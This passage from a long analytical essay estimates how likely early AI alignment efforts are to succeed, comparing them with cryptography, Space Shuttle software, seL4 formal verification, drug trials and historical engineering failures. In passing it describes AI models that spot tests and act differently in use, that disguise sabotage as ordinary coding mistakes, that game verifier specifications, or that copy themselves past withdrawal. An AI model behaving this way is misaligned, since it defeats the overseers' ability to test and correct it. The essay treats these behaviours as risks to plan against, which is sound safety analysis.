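Yudkowsky draws a much darker conclusion from the field. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the sequel to his dialogue about hashed passwords, an investor asks a security expert to help a start-up building drones that buy and sell goods. The company's head sees no great problem because he doesn't intend to program the drones to give money away.

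Yudkowsky uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining particular attacks and guarding against each one. He says it takes a "security mindset" to remove the weak point itself, as hashing does for passwords. The security expert in his dialogue thinks ordinary paranoia might be enough for a simple system built from well-tested parts, but not for a complicated new one that has to withstand attack. The expert estimates that making a new system secure would add at least 50% or two years to its development time, whichever is less, and calls even that very optimistic.

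The title refers to how the chance of success responds to improvements. If the probability of success is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and Yudkowsky thinks good advice multiplies the odds. Suppose it multiplies them by five. A project that starts at a million to one against moves to 200,000 to one against, which raises its chance of success by about 0.0004 percentage points. The same advice raises the chance of a project that starts at 15% to 47%.

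The result then depends on the starting odds, and the million-to-one figure comes from a fictional story. Bernstein's count suggests far better odds for specialists, since 52% of the schemes from 2017 had no known break six years later. Starting from those odds, the same advice would raise the chance of success to about 85%.

This does not refute Yudkowsky, because the designers of those schemes expected attack from the start, and he thinks most technology projects have nobody who thinks that way. The question is whether the people responsible for aligning AI work more like cryptographers or like the drone company.

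### Why banks survive insecure software

Much of the economy runs on insecure software. In a comment under *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a reader who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy asked whether lax security was a mistake at all. The commenter believed that thieves already have most people's card details, but that customers rarely lose much because banks can reimburse them. On this view, fraud is a small running cost for the banks, and the elaborate precautions experts recommend might cost more than they save. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, which is less than 1% of world output.

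Yudkowsky's expert accepts part of this. If a product's failure would destroy nothing important, it is probably better to fix bugs as they appear.

Banks can tolerate fraud because the losses are small, numerous and repairable. Suppose a bank has ten million customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $500 a year. The bank can expect to pay out about $50 million a year and budget for it. A 1% chance of a single $5 billion loss has the same average cost, but the loss could destroy the bank.

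Some alignment failures resemble card fraud in that the damage can be repaired afterward. If a user tricks a chatbot into writing something offensive, for example, the company can block the user and retrain the model. But if a failure ended human control over AI, people could no longer repair the damage.

The comparison with banks also assumes that attackers won't change much. The commenter asked whether fraudsters were about to become suddenly more numerous or more powerful. Doubting this was reasonable in 2017, but it is less reasonable now that a model can search an operating system for vulnerabilities for under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but accept that attackers could have the advantage at first.

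### Carrying the figures over to alignment

Judging from the cryptographic record, a new design has roughly a 70% chance of withstanding determined attackers for one year and a 52% chance for six. These figures are a starting point for estimating the odds that a first critical try at AI alignment succeeds, if that try has to survive a search for its faults. The record of deployed software is a better guide to the failure rate that remains after repair. It suggests that years of repair make flaws rarer but don't eliminate them, and that a better searcher can find enough new flaws to undo some of the apparent progress.

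These figures apply when people write jailbreaks, or when a capable agent has a reason to get around safeguards, as in the attack on Hugging Face. They are too pessimistic for faults that would only be exposed by chance.

The cryptographic figure needs correcting even where there is a search. Alignment lacks the short, exact description and agreed definition of failure that a cryptographic scheme has, which should lower the estimate. On the other hand, cryptographers count a scheme as broken when an attack needs fewer resources than it should, even if the attack is still impractical. Attackers in a public contest also get the full design and unlimited attempts, whereas developers can limit what a model learns about its safeguards and shut it down if they catch it trying to evade them.

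These differences are hard to weigh against each other, but the most serious is probably the lack of an agreed definition of failure, because developers may not recognise a failure when they see one.

AES doesn't prove that experts can get a new design right, because it won a contest and citing it alone leaves out the designs that lost. Treating the OpenBSD flaw as 27 years of failure is the opposite mistake. The flaw went unreported for that long, but attackers may never have used it.

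## The record and cost of near-defect-free software

Most teams stop looking for faults when a product is good enough to sell. A few have had the money and a strong enough reason to keep looking. Their results suggest how far careful engineering can reduce the failure rate, and how much effort that takes.

### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The Shuttle's main program controlled its engines, steering and landing. It had about 420,000 lines of code, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), and about 275 people worked on it. Fishman's *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) reports one error in each of the last three versions and a total of 17 in the last 11. Commercial programs of similar complexity, it says, would have 5,000. Hofstra University's teaching slide *Software Engineering* gives a rule of thumb of 25 errors per 1,000 lines for standard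 software and two for good software. At those rates, a program of the same size would have about 10,500 errors if it were standard and 840 if it were good.

The group's annual budget was $35 million, according to C2 Wiki's *They Write The Right Stuff*, a summary of Fishman's article. That is about $83 per line a year. Ganssle, who writes about firmware (software built into devices), estimates that most of it costs $20 to $40 per line. A year's upkeep of the Shuttle software cost at least twice as much per line as ordinary firmware. The whole process of developing and assuring the flight software cost about $100 million a year, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993).

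The team treated each error as evidence of a fault in its own methods. After removing an error, it traced the cause, changed the step that had let the error through, and searched the rest of the program for similar errors.

The error counts can include only errors that somebody has found. James Orr, who helped check the software, reports in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015) that the program still held over 300 undiscovered errors when the Challenger broke up in 1986, an accident that software did not cause. Finding them took another 25 years. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, rejects claims that the software was "perfect" or "bug free", although she considers it a remarkable achievement.

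By early 1993, engineers had reported 16 errors in released versions that could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew. The National Research Council found that eight of these were in code that flew, but none of the eight caused trouble in flight. Twelve less severe errors did cause trouble in flight, and three of them threatened the mission.

NASA's risk analysis estimated the chance of a fatal software failure during ascent at 1 in 600 for the Shuttle's first flight and 1 in 4,400 for one of its last. The total risk of losing the crew and vehicle fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90, so software accounted for about 2% of the risk both times. The Shuttle flew 135 times without a fatal software failure, but by the rule of three this shows only that the rate was probably below 1 in 45, so the flight record alone could not have confirmed estimates this low.

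### A kernel with a proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The proof covers every possible input, including any an attacker might choose, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Formal verification is therefore the only method here whose results should be as reliable against an adversary as against chance, provided its assumptions are true.

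The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do with the machine. In 2009 its developers finished proving that its code does what its specification requires. Gernot Heiser, whose research group built seL4, reports about 8,500 lines of code, 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 lines of handwritten proof (microkerneldude, *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, 2025).

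Heiser says that the proof of the seL4 kernel took 11 person-years, and that the often-quoted figure of 20 includes tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, so even by his count the proof took five times as much work as the program. The developers thought they could build and verify another kernel of this kind in eight person-years.

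| Software | Approximate cost per line |
|---|---|
| Ordinary firmware | $20–40 |
| A second verified kernel (the developers' estimate) | $127 |
| seL4, including its proof and tools | $362 |
| Conventional high-security certification | $1,000 |

The last figure is an industry rule of thumb from Trustworthy Systems, Heiser's group. The group points out that such certification gives less assurance than the proof.

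seL4 cost roughly 9 to 18 times as much per line as ordinary firmware. But kernels are hard to write even without a proof, so a fairer comparison is with Pistachio, an unverified microkernel that specialists had built at a university a few years earlier. seL4 cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio, according to microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016).

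The proof also exposed defects that testing had missed. Before the developers began checking the C code in earnest, student projects and other work had exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144, mainly typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification, and places that someone had forgotten to update.

Larger programs may take far more work to verify. Heiser cites research that found the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of what it proves. If that continued to hold, a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need about 16 million lines of proof. Engineers can reduce the work by dividing a system into parts and verifying each separately, but this only helps if the parts are largely independent, and seL4's are not.

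### Why testing runs out

Some safety-critical systems are required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that a requirement of this kind prompted a well-known paper on the limits of testing. To show by testing that a system meets the requirement, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three, or some 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the time to 34 years, but each copy would need realistic inputs and some way of recognising a wrong output.

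In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating a program's reliability growth curve. They used data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth.

They extended each curve to the point where a flight-control program would have one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight. Finding the last bug before that point would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. A fault that causes failure once in n inputs takes about n inputs to find, and each repair leaves rarer faults behind, so the next one takes longer to find.

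Testing takes much less time for systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. AI developers can also run tests faster than real time, but the speed helps little unless they solve the problem of building tests that resemble a real opportunity to do great harm.

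Engineers also have other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and the structure of the system. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that combining this evidence with test results would support stronger claims, but not claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

Such software may be far more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. But a developer who claims a rate of one failure in a billion hours for an AI system must be relying on something other than tests, and it is reasonable to ask what that is.

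### Versions that fail together

If nobody can show that one program is reliable enough, engineers might have three teams write it separately and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours. Testers can check each version's failure rate in a feasible time.

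In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments had the same result. A likely reason is that programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

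Shared faults are also easy to miss. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run such a system for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, and conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

The Shuttle carried four main computers that ran identical copies of the program. This protected the crew from a broken computer but not from a programming error. In September 1981, such an error froze all four computers while astronauts in a simulator were practising an emergency landing in Spain. The same error had been in the software on the Shuttle's first flight that April. According to Orr, it took effect only if the computers detected a third engine failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. That was very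 unlikely to happen by chance, but anyone able to choose when the engines failed could have triggered the error at the first attempt.

The crew recovered by switching to a backup system with different software, so a second design can help even when the two designs' failures are not fully independent. For alignment, the danger is in multiplying failure rates as if they were independent. If three AI monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same action one time in a million. But if they learned from similar data and share a blind spot, the rate could be close to 1%.

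### Correct programs with the wrong specification

In May 1992, the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour were trying to reach a stranded satellite when the program that calculated their approach failed to produce an answer. Some of its numbers had more decimal places than the limits it compared them with, so the calculation never converged. The software had passed its tests because it met its requirements, which specified the mismatched precision. Ground staff sent up a suitable value and saved the mission.

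After an earlier precision error, a contractor had searched the main program and found over 3,400 places where the code mixed the two kinds of number. To save money, NASA had limited the detailed analysis to functions it considered critical to safety, which excluded the approach calculation. The National Research Council thought a fuller analysis might well have caught the problem. It also found that inspectors generally checked the code against the requirements without asking whether the requirements were right.

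The same kind of mistake had much worse consequences in Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The design let MCAS act on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two, and act again after the pilots had corrected it. Faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes. The software did what its designers had specified, so a proof that the code met its specification would have succeeded.

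Formally verified programs also fail where they interact with unverified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that run across several machines and that their developers had proved correct. It found 16 bugs, mostly at this boundary. None were in the verified protocols themselves, and the bugs came from wrong assumptions about everything outside those protocols.

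### What a neural network lacks

Much of what made the seL4 kernel provable is missing for neural networks, because nobody designs their weights one by one. In the first and larger stage of the seL4 proof, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants, which are facts that remain true whatever the kernel does. Nobody has a comparable set of invariants for a large language model. seL4's developers could work theirs out because they had designed the kernel, and they could change the code when it was awkward to prove.

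Retraining is a further problem for verification, because it can change weights throughout the network. In seL4, one optimisation that altered less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to verify again, or 17% of the original proof effort.

The Shuttle team's routine carries over better, because developers can apply it to the training process. OpenAI followed the first steps of that routine when it traced ChatGPT's goblins to a reward and removed that reward. The search for similar faults is the hardest step to copy, because developers can look through rewards and training data but have no readable program to search.

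A more serious problem is that alignment has no full specification to prove a system against. It also lacks the agreed definition of failure that cryptographers have. The cost multiples from seL4, two or three times a comparable kernel and perhaps ten times ordinary firmware, are better read as a minimum for alignment, because they cover only the cost of meeting a specification once it has been written. A budget for safe AI based on $362 a line would leave out the cost of writing the specification, which may be the largest item.

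### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to use formal methods without proving anything about a model's weights directly. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's behaviour will stay within the specification. The proof could cover a proposed action, or a simpler program that the AI has written, so the AI itself could remain opaque. The proof might also only limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

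Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear are physical. To prove that a new molecule will not hurt anyone, researchers would need a far more complete model of the human body than any they have. The objection seems right for open-ended dangers, and the 737 MAX shows how much can depend on one bad assumption about a sensor. The objection is weaker where engineers already have good models, as they do for software and some machinery. Even a very capable AI might be safe to use there if it could act only through proposals that pass a formal verifier.

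The strongest reason to revisit the idea is that AI can now write proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could take formal specifications and write programs with proofs that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, which has a lot of built-in automation, but on only 27% in Lean, where they had to supply more of the proof. Most of the tasks were far smaller than a kernel. In April 2025 Heiser still gave automatic provers "a snowball's chance in hell" of soon verifying anything as complex as seL4, though he was discussing conventional provers rather than language models. Models have improved quickly since then, so neither the success rates nor the 11 person-years is a safe guide to future costs.

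No one has to trust an AI to accept its proof, because a small, separate program can check each step, but the specification has no such check. Heiser gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only a list of the right length in ascending order, a program that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would meet it. If the specification also requires every returned number to come from the original list, a program could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. To rule this out, the specification must also require each number to appear as often as it did in the original list.

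A human programmer would be unlikely to write either of the faulty programs. A model trained to get programs past a verifier might well write one if it were easier to find than a correct sorting program. Cheap proofs would remove much of the labour that made seL4 expensive, but people would have to write specifications that withstand a search for loopholes, and nobody has yet written one for the behaviour of a general-purpose AI.

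## The record of drug development

Nobody has a full specification of the human body, so drug makers cannot prove that a new compound is safe before people take it. They test it on animals, then on a few people, then on many more. AI developers are in a similar position, since they train systems they cannot fully explain and learn what those systems do mainly by testing them. Drug companies have worked this way for more than 60 years, and their results show how often a drug that looked good at one stage fails at the next, and what the tests miss.

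### How many candidates get through

A compound that does well in cells and animals enters Phase I, in which researchers give it to a small number of people, mainly to check that it is safe. Phase II tests whether it works against a particular disease. Phase III repeats the test on more patients and often compares the drug with existing treatments. The company then asks a regulator for approval.

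Citeline, a data company, publishes the most widely used pass rates. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives its figures for 2014 to 2023, which update a study of 2011 to 2020 by Citeline and the trade group BIO. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) uses a larger set of records from 2000 to 2015.

| Stage | Citeline and BIO, 2011–2020 | Chancellor, 2014–2023 | Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 |
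|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 47.3% | 66.4% |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 28.0% | misprinted |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 55.0% | 59.0%, including review |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% | 91.8% | |
| Phase I to approval | 7.9% | 6.7% | 13.8% |

The misprint came from a formatting problem in Excel, according to the *Corrigendum* by Wong, Siah and Lo (2018).

Much of the gap between 7% and 14% probably comes from different counting methods. Citeline calculates the pass rate for each phase and multiplies the rates together. Wong and colleagues follow each drug from start to finish. If a drug has records for Phases I and III but none for Phase II, they assume it passed Phase II. They think this may explain their higher figures.

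Success rates depend more on the disease than on the method. In Wong and colleagues' data, 3.4% of cancer programmes reached approval, against 33.4% of programmes for vaccines against infectious diseases. A single success rate for all drugs, such as 10%, averages over this roughly tenfold range.

The failure rate of drug candidates has not improved in the long run, even though biologists have learned a great deal. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 estimates going back to 1963. On average, 89.7% of candidates entering trials failed to reach the market in the 1960s, 79.5% in the 1980s and 90.8% in the 2010s.

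AI tools may be starting to help drugs pass early trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies recently passed Phase I, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. They did no better than those programmes in Phase II, which has the lowest pass rate, and the sample was small. Industry-wide success rates were the same as the year before.

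### What the failures measure

Companies choose how much risk to take, so a failure rate of 90% does not necessarily mean that nine drugs in ten are too hard for anyone to get right. As Chancellor points out, a company that wanted every programme to succeed would make only close copies of existing drugs. The Phase I pass rate also fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to under 40% in 2021–2023, partly because companies now look for early signs that a drug works and drop it sooner if they see none.

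Filipova and colleagues, several of whom belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, blame animal tests for much of the failure in drug development. A critic replied that the failure rate might be mainly an economic equilibrium, in which companies keep taking on harder problems until further risk is no longer profitable. The team responded in *Six decades of evidence* (September 2026) that the critic's evidence does not establish this.

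The dispute is unsettled, but if the economic explanation is right, AI developers who become better at aligning models may use the improvement to release more capable ones. Their failure rate could then stay constant for decades while their methods improved, as the failure rate in drug development has.

*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered their decisive trials between 1998 and 2008. Of these, 344 failed. Among the failures, 57% did not work well enough, 17% were unsafe, and 22% failed for commercial reasons. About 30% of all 640 drugs therefore failed for lack of effect and 9% for safety. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* summarises two later surveys, in which safety accounted for 24% and 28% of the failures with a stated reason, and lack of effect for 52% and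 56%.

Drugs' safety failures are relevant to alignment because both concern harm. Efficacy failures are relevant too, because a method of aligning AI is a kind of treatment, and it may look good in a small model and then have no effect on a large one. Commercial failures are mostly not relevant. Non-biological reasons account for about 23.5% of failures in Filipova and colleagues' data, and leaving those out raises Chancellor's 6.7% success rate to about 8.6%.

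The 8.6% figure is the chance that a single candidate succeeds, and alignment needs only one method that works. With 26 independent methods at 8.6% each, the chance of at least one success would be 90%. But alignment methods are unlikely to be independent. Many rely on people or other models to judge a model's behaviour, so a weakness in that judgment could defeat many methods at once.

### Harms that appear after approval

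Some drug safety problems emerge only after approval. Downing and colleagues studied all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. According to the summary of their 2017 paper in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, 71 of the drugs (32%) were later withdrawn, given a new label warning of the most serious kind, or made the subject of a public safety notice. For half of them, the first of these events came more than 4.2 years after approval.

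Most of these events were warnings. Only three were withdrawals, or about 1.4% of the drugs over a typical follow-up of nearly 12 years. Using 32% as the share of approved drugs that turned out to be unacceptable therefore makes that share look more than 20 times too large. The withdrawal rate probably understates the share with a serious undetected risk, because a drug can stay on sale with a new warning if its benefits are large enough.

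The trials are small and short, which explains much of the delay. The Hospitalist reports that most of the decisive trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, even a trial of 3,000 patients with no case of some harm rules out only rates above one in 1,000. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 5,000, there is a 55% chance that no case will occur in a trial where all 3,000 patients take it, and a 74% chance if half of them take a placebo. If a million patients later took the drug, there would be about 200 cases.

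Harms that resemble ordinary illness are even harder to detect. If 1% of patients would have a heart attack anyway, about 15 of 1,500 patients on a placebo will have one. If a drug raises the risk by a fifth, about 18 of 1,500 patients taking it will have one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among a million patients, the drug would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks. Testers of AI models face the same difficulty with sabotage that looks like an ordinary coding mistake. They would have to detect a small rise in the rate of mistakes, which takes far more trials than spotting an act that an honest model would never commit.

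### Fialuridine

In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, to 15 patients who were due to take it for 24 weeks. Laboratory animals had tolerated it, and patients in earlier trials had taken it for up to four weeks without obvious liver damage. In the 13th week a patient's liver failed, and the researchers stopped the trial. Seven patients developed severe liver damage, which kept getting worse after they stopped taking the drug. Five died, and the other two survived with liver transplants.

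Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. It gradually entered the DNA of the patients' mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and the cells took weeks to fail. Researchers later found that a protein carries the drug into human mitochondria but not into those of mice.

More patients would not have made the earlier trials safe to rely on. If 3,000 people had taken the drug for four weeks without liver failure, the rule of three would have put the risk over four weeks below one in 1,000. Nearly half the patients in the longer trial would still have suffered severe damage. Likewise, a million short tests of an AI agent are weak evidence of what it will do three weeks into a task, when it has built up a long record of its own work and perhaps access nobody meant it to have. At least some tests need to run as long as the intended use.

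The mice also illustrate a separate problem with testing a weaker model and deploying a stronger one. They lacked the part that made the drug dangerous, so no dose could have harmed them in this way. Similarly, tests on a model too weak to work out that it is being tested cannot show how a model that can would behave. Researchers can sometimes supply the missing part, as they did when mice with human liver cells later developed the same damage. AI researchers do something comparable when they tell a model what its grader prefers, instead of waiting for a model that can find out for itself.

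### TGN1412

In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by stimulating certain immune cells. Per kilogram of body weight, their dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, although they received it faster. Within about 90 minutes they began having a violent immune reaction, and all six needed intensive care. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

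The 500-fold safety margin did not protect the men because it came from tests on animals that could not react in the same way. The antibody acts on a receptor found on one important type of human immune cell but missing from the corresponding cells in monkeys. Staff had also started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the drug before the first man's reaction made the danger clear.

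An expert group appointed by the British government recommended basing a risky drug's first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, and treating one person before the others. Researchers later tested the same antibody starting at a thousandth of the 2006 dose, and volunteers tolerated it.

A developer would repeat the mistake by reasoning that a new model is safe with access to ten computers because its predecessor behaved well with access to 5,000. The stronger model may be able to do things with ten computers that the weaker one could not do with any number. The expert group's advice applies fairly directly to AI. A developer can start from the least access that would let the new model do harm, release one copy first, and wait longer than the harm would take to appear.

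Both trials are well known because disasters on this scale are rare in early human testing, so they show how tests can mislead but not how often. A 2026 review, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, gives a rough frequency for one area, acute-injury treatments that had been tested in small rodents. Only three of 83 drugs won approval as new treatments for the injury they targeted. Under a looser definition of success, seven succeeded, but six of those later raised major safety concerns that the earlier studies had missed. The numbers are small, but they give little support for treating success in a weaker system as near-proof of success in a stronger one.

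### Where alignment differs

Unlike a drug, a model could recognise that it is being tested, pass every stage and then act differently in use, so the 32% and 1.4% are probably too low for such a model. Medicine does have opponents that adapt, such as bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. Yet in Wong and colleagues' data, drugs for infectious diseases reached approval 25.2% of the time, well above the average. Resistance often spreads only after a drug is in wide use, so drugs that do well in trials can still fail later.

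The number of patients taking a new drug grows from dozens to thousands over several years, whereas a company can release a new AI model to millions of people in a day. Companies can choose not to, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. A regulator can also withdraw a drug, but an AI system that had copied itself or gained control of important infrastructure might be much harder to withdraw. The record of approved drugs is therefore a suitable guide to AI failures that people can notice and reverse, but too optimistic a guide to other failures.

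Other differences favour alignment. Developers can run the same model a million times from the same starting point and examine its weights, while doctors cannot return a patient to the state before treatment. Filipova and colleagues cite figures of more than 13 years and up to $6 billion to develop an average successful drug. Much of that time is spent finding patients and waiting for results, and Roland names slow enrolment as an important cause of recent delays. Testing an alignment method will therefore probably take less than 13 years, except where a harm takes months of real use to develop.

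Of the drugs that enter Phase III, after doing well in smaller human trials, 55% to 58% pass. This is the closest figure for the chance that a first critical try at alignment succeeds. If the alignment method has worked only in much weaker models, a better comparison is the 7% to 14% of drugs entering Phase I that reach approval, since these have usually been tested only in animals. Both figures should be lowered if the strong model can recognise tests, but nobody has measured by how much.

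### Staged trials for AI

Some people want to borrow the approval procedure for drugs as well as the numbers. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA's methods to propose oversight of large AI models, under which developers would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised several difficulties in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A drug is a fixed compound with a stated use, but it is hard to define the regulated product when developers keep modifying a model and others build on it. Harm from AI may also spread beyond the people who use it, and regulators may not know in advance which harms to test for.

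These objections are stronger against a licence than against testing in stages. Even if no regulator can define the product, a company can decide beforehand which results would stop it from giving a model more users or more access. It would have to repeat the tests after substantial changes to the model, but repeating tests costs less for a model than for a drug.

Stages also produce knowledge when a drug fails. London and Kimmelman argue in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* that a well-designed trial of a failed drug can still correct a theory of the disease or show the limits of a treatment already in use. Other researchers can learn from a failed trial only if they see the results, which companies have often withheld. Of the 344 failed drugs in *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development*, only 138 had their decisive trial results published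 in a peer-reviewed journal. AI companies that stop a model at an early stage would have similar commercial reasons not to disclose why.

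## Fields that became safe by learning from failures

Drug companies test a new compound in stages so that a bad one harms few people. The makers of early boilers, bridges and jet aircraft also ran tests, but they learned much of what they knew from designs that failed in service. These products are now very safe, so people who expect alignment to go well often cite these fields. But making them safe took decades and thousands of deaths, and engineers could try again after each disaster.

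### Steamboat boilers

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite an estimate that exploding steamboat boilers killed 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. For the western rivers, they combined records of lost boats with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Pooling their yearly figures gives these rates:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Deaths per year |
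|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 38 | 196 | 18 |
| 1848–1852 | 8 | 106 | 180 |
| 1856–1860 | 2 | 29 | 80 |

The risk of a steamboat explosion per mile traveled fell by almost four-fifths before Congress passed an effective law. Yet annual deaths rose tenfold, because traffic grew nearly twentyfold and each explosion killed more people as boats became larger and more crowded. A 19th-century writer in Scientific American recalled that disasters were "constantly on the increase" before 1852, which was roughly true of the number of disasters but not of the risk per mile. An AI company could likewise make its models fail less often per task every year while the total harm rose.

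By the same figures, about 240 explosions killed about 2,500 people on the western rivers from 1825 to 1852. Much of the improvement in those years came from craftsmen making small changes to a design that had settled early. For example, they added a separately powered water pump to prevent explosions at or near docks, where most occurred. Crews kept the fires burning during stops, but the pumps ran off the engine and stopped with it, so the water level fell and the exposed metal weakened.

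Scientific knowledge came more slowly. In 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people, members of Congress discussed banning high-pressure engines. They had almost no information about boilers and dropped the idea, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1830 another explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate.

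The Institute's team ran experiments from 1831 to 1836, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. It disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into a hot, dry boiler lowered the pressure. But apart from publishing the report in its own journal, the Institute printed only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The findings reached a wide audience only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

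Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people. The law required two inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income was the $5 fee that owners paid for each inspection. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect.

The Act of 1852 was much more specific. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. The government paid them, and they could order repairs and license engineers. In 1853 the explosion rate was 77% lower than the earlier trend implied, and in 1860 it was still 42% lower. Pumps and gauges that had spread just before the Act may explain some of the drop, and Langlois and colleagues suspect that government-funded research improved safety more than regulation did. The regulators made mistakes too. In *The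 Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) treats a Treasury-introduced safety device as a failure of scientific technology.

The Act did not cover factories, and disasters on the rivers continued. In 1865 boilers exploded on the overloaded steamboat *Sultana* and killed well over 1,000 people. The following year a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured and lost money when they burst. Even so, *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology*, a teaching page from History Skills, reports more than 1,200 American boiler explosions between 1880 and 1890. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Massachusetts killed 58 people, and the state wrote its own construction rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) adopted a national code in 1914, about a century after boiler explosions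 began killing Americans, and many states later made it law.

### Bridges and the thirty-year pattern

Engineers can also lose knowledge that their predecessors had. In a 1977 study of 143 structural accidents, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker picked out a series of major bridge failures: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and several box-girder bridges around 1970. In *The 30 year failure cycle*, Brady explains their finding that the designers had generally followed the accepted methods of their day. In early bridges of each type, engineers could ignore some factor because it mattered so little. As they built longer or lighter bridges, that factor became important enough to destroy one.

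The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction when members under compression buckled, killing 75 workers. Its engineers had lengthened the main span without properly recalculating the weight.

The engineers at Tacoma Narrows overlooked wind. In the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew that wind could shake a suspension bridge apart, so he stiffened his decks with trusses and extra ties. This worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left the stiffening out. The deck at Tacoma Narrows weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, which had opened nine years earlier. Other suspension bridges had already moved in the wind, some alarmingly. Tacoma Narrows collapsed four months after it opened, and its replacement had stiffening trusses.

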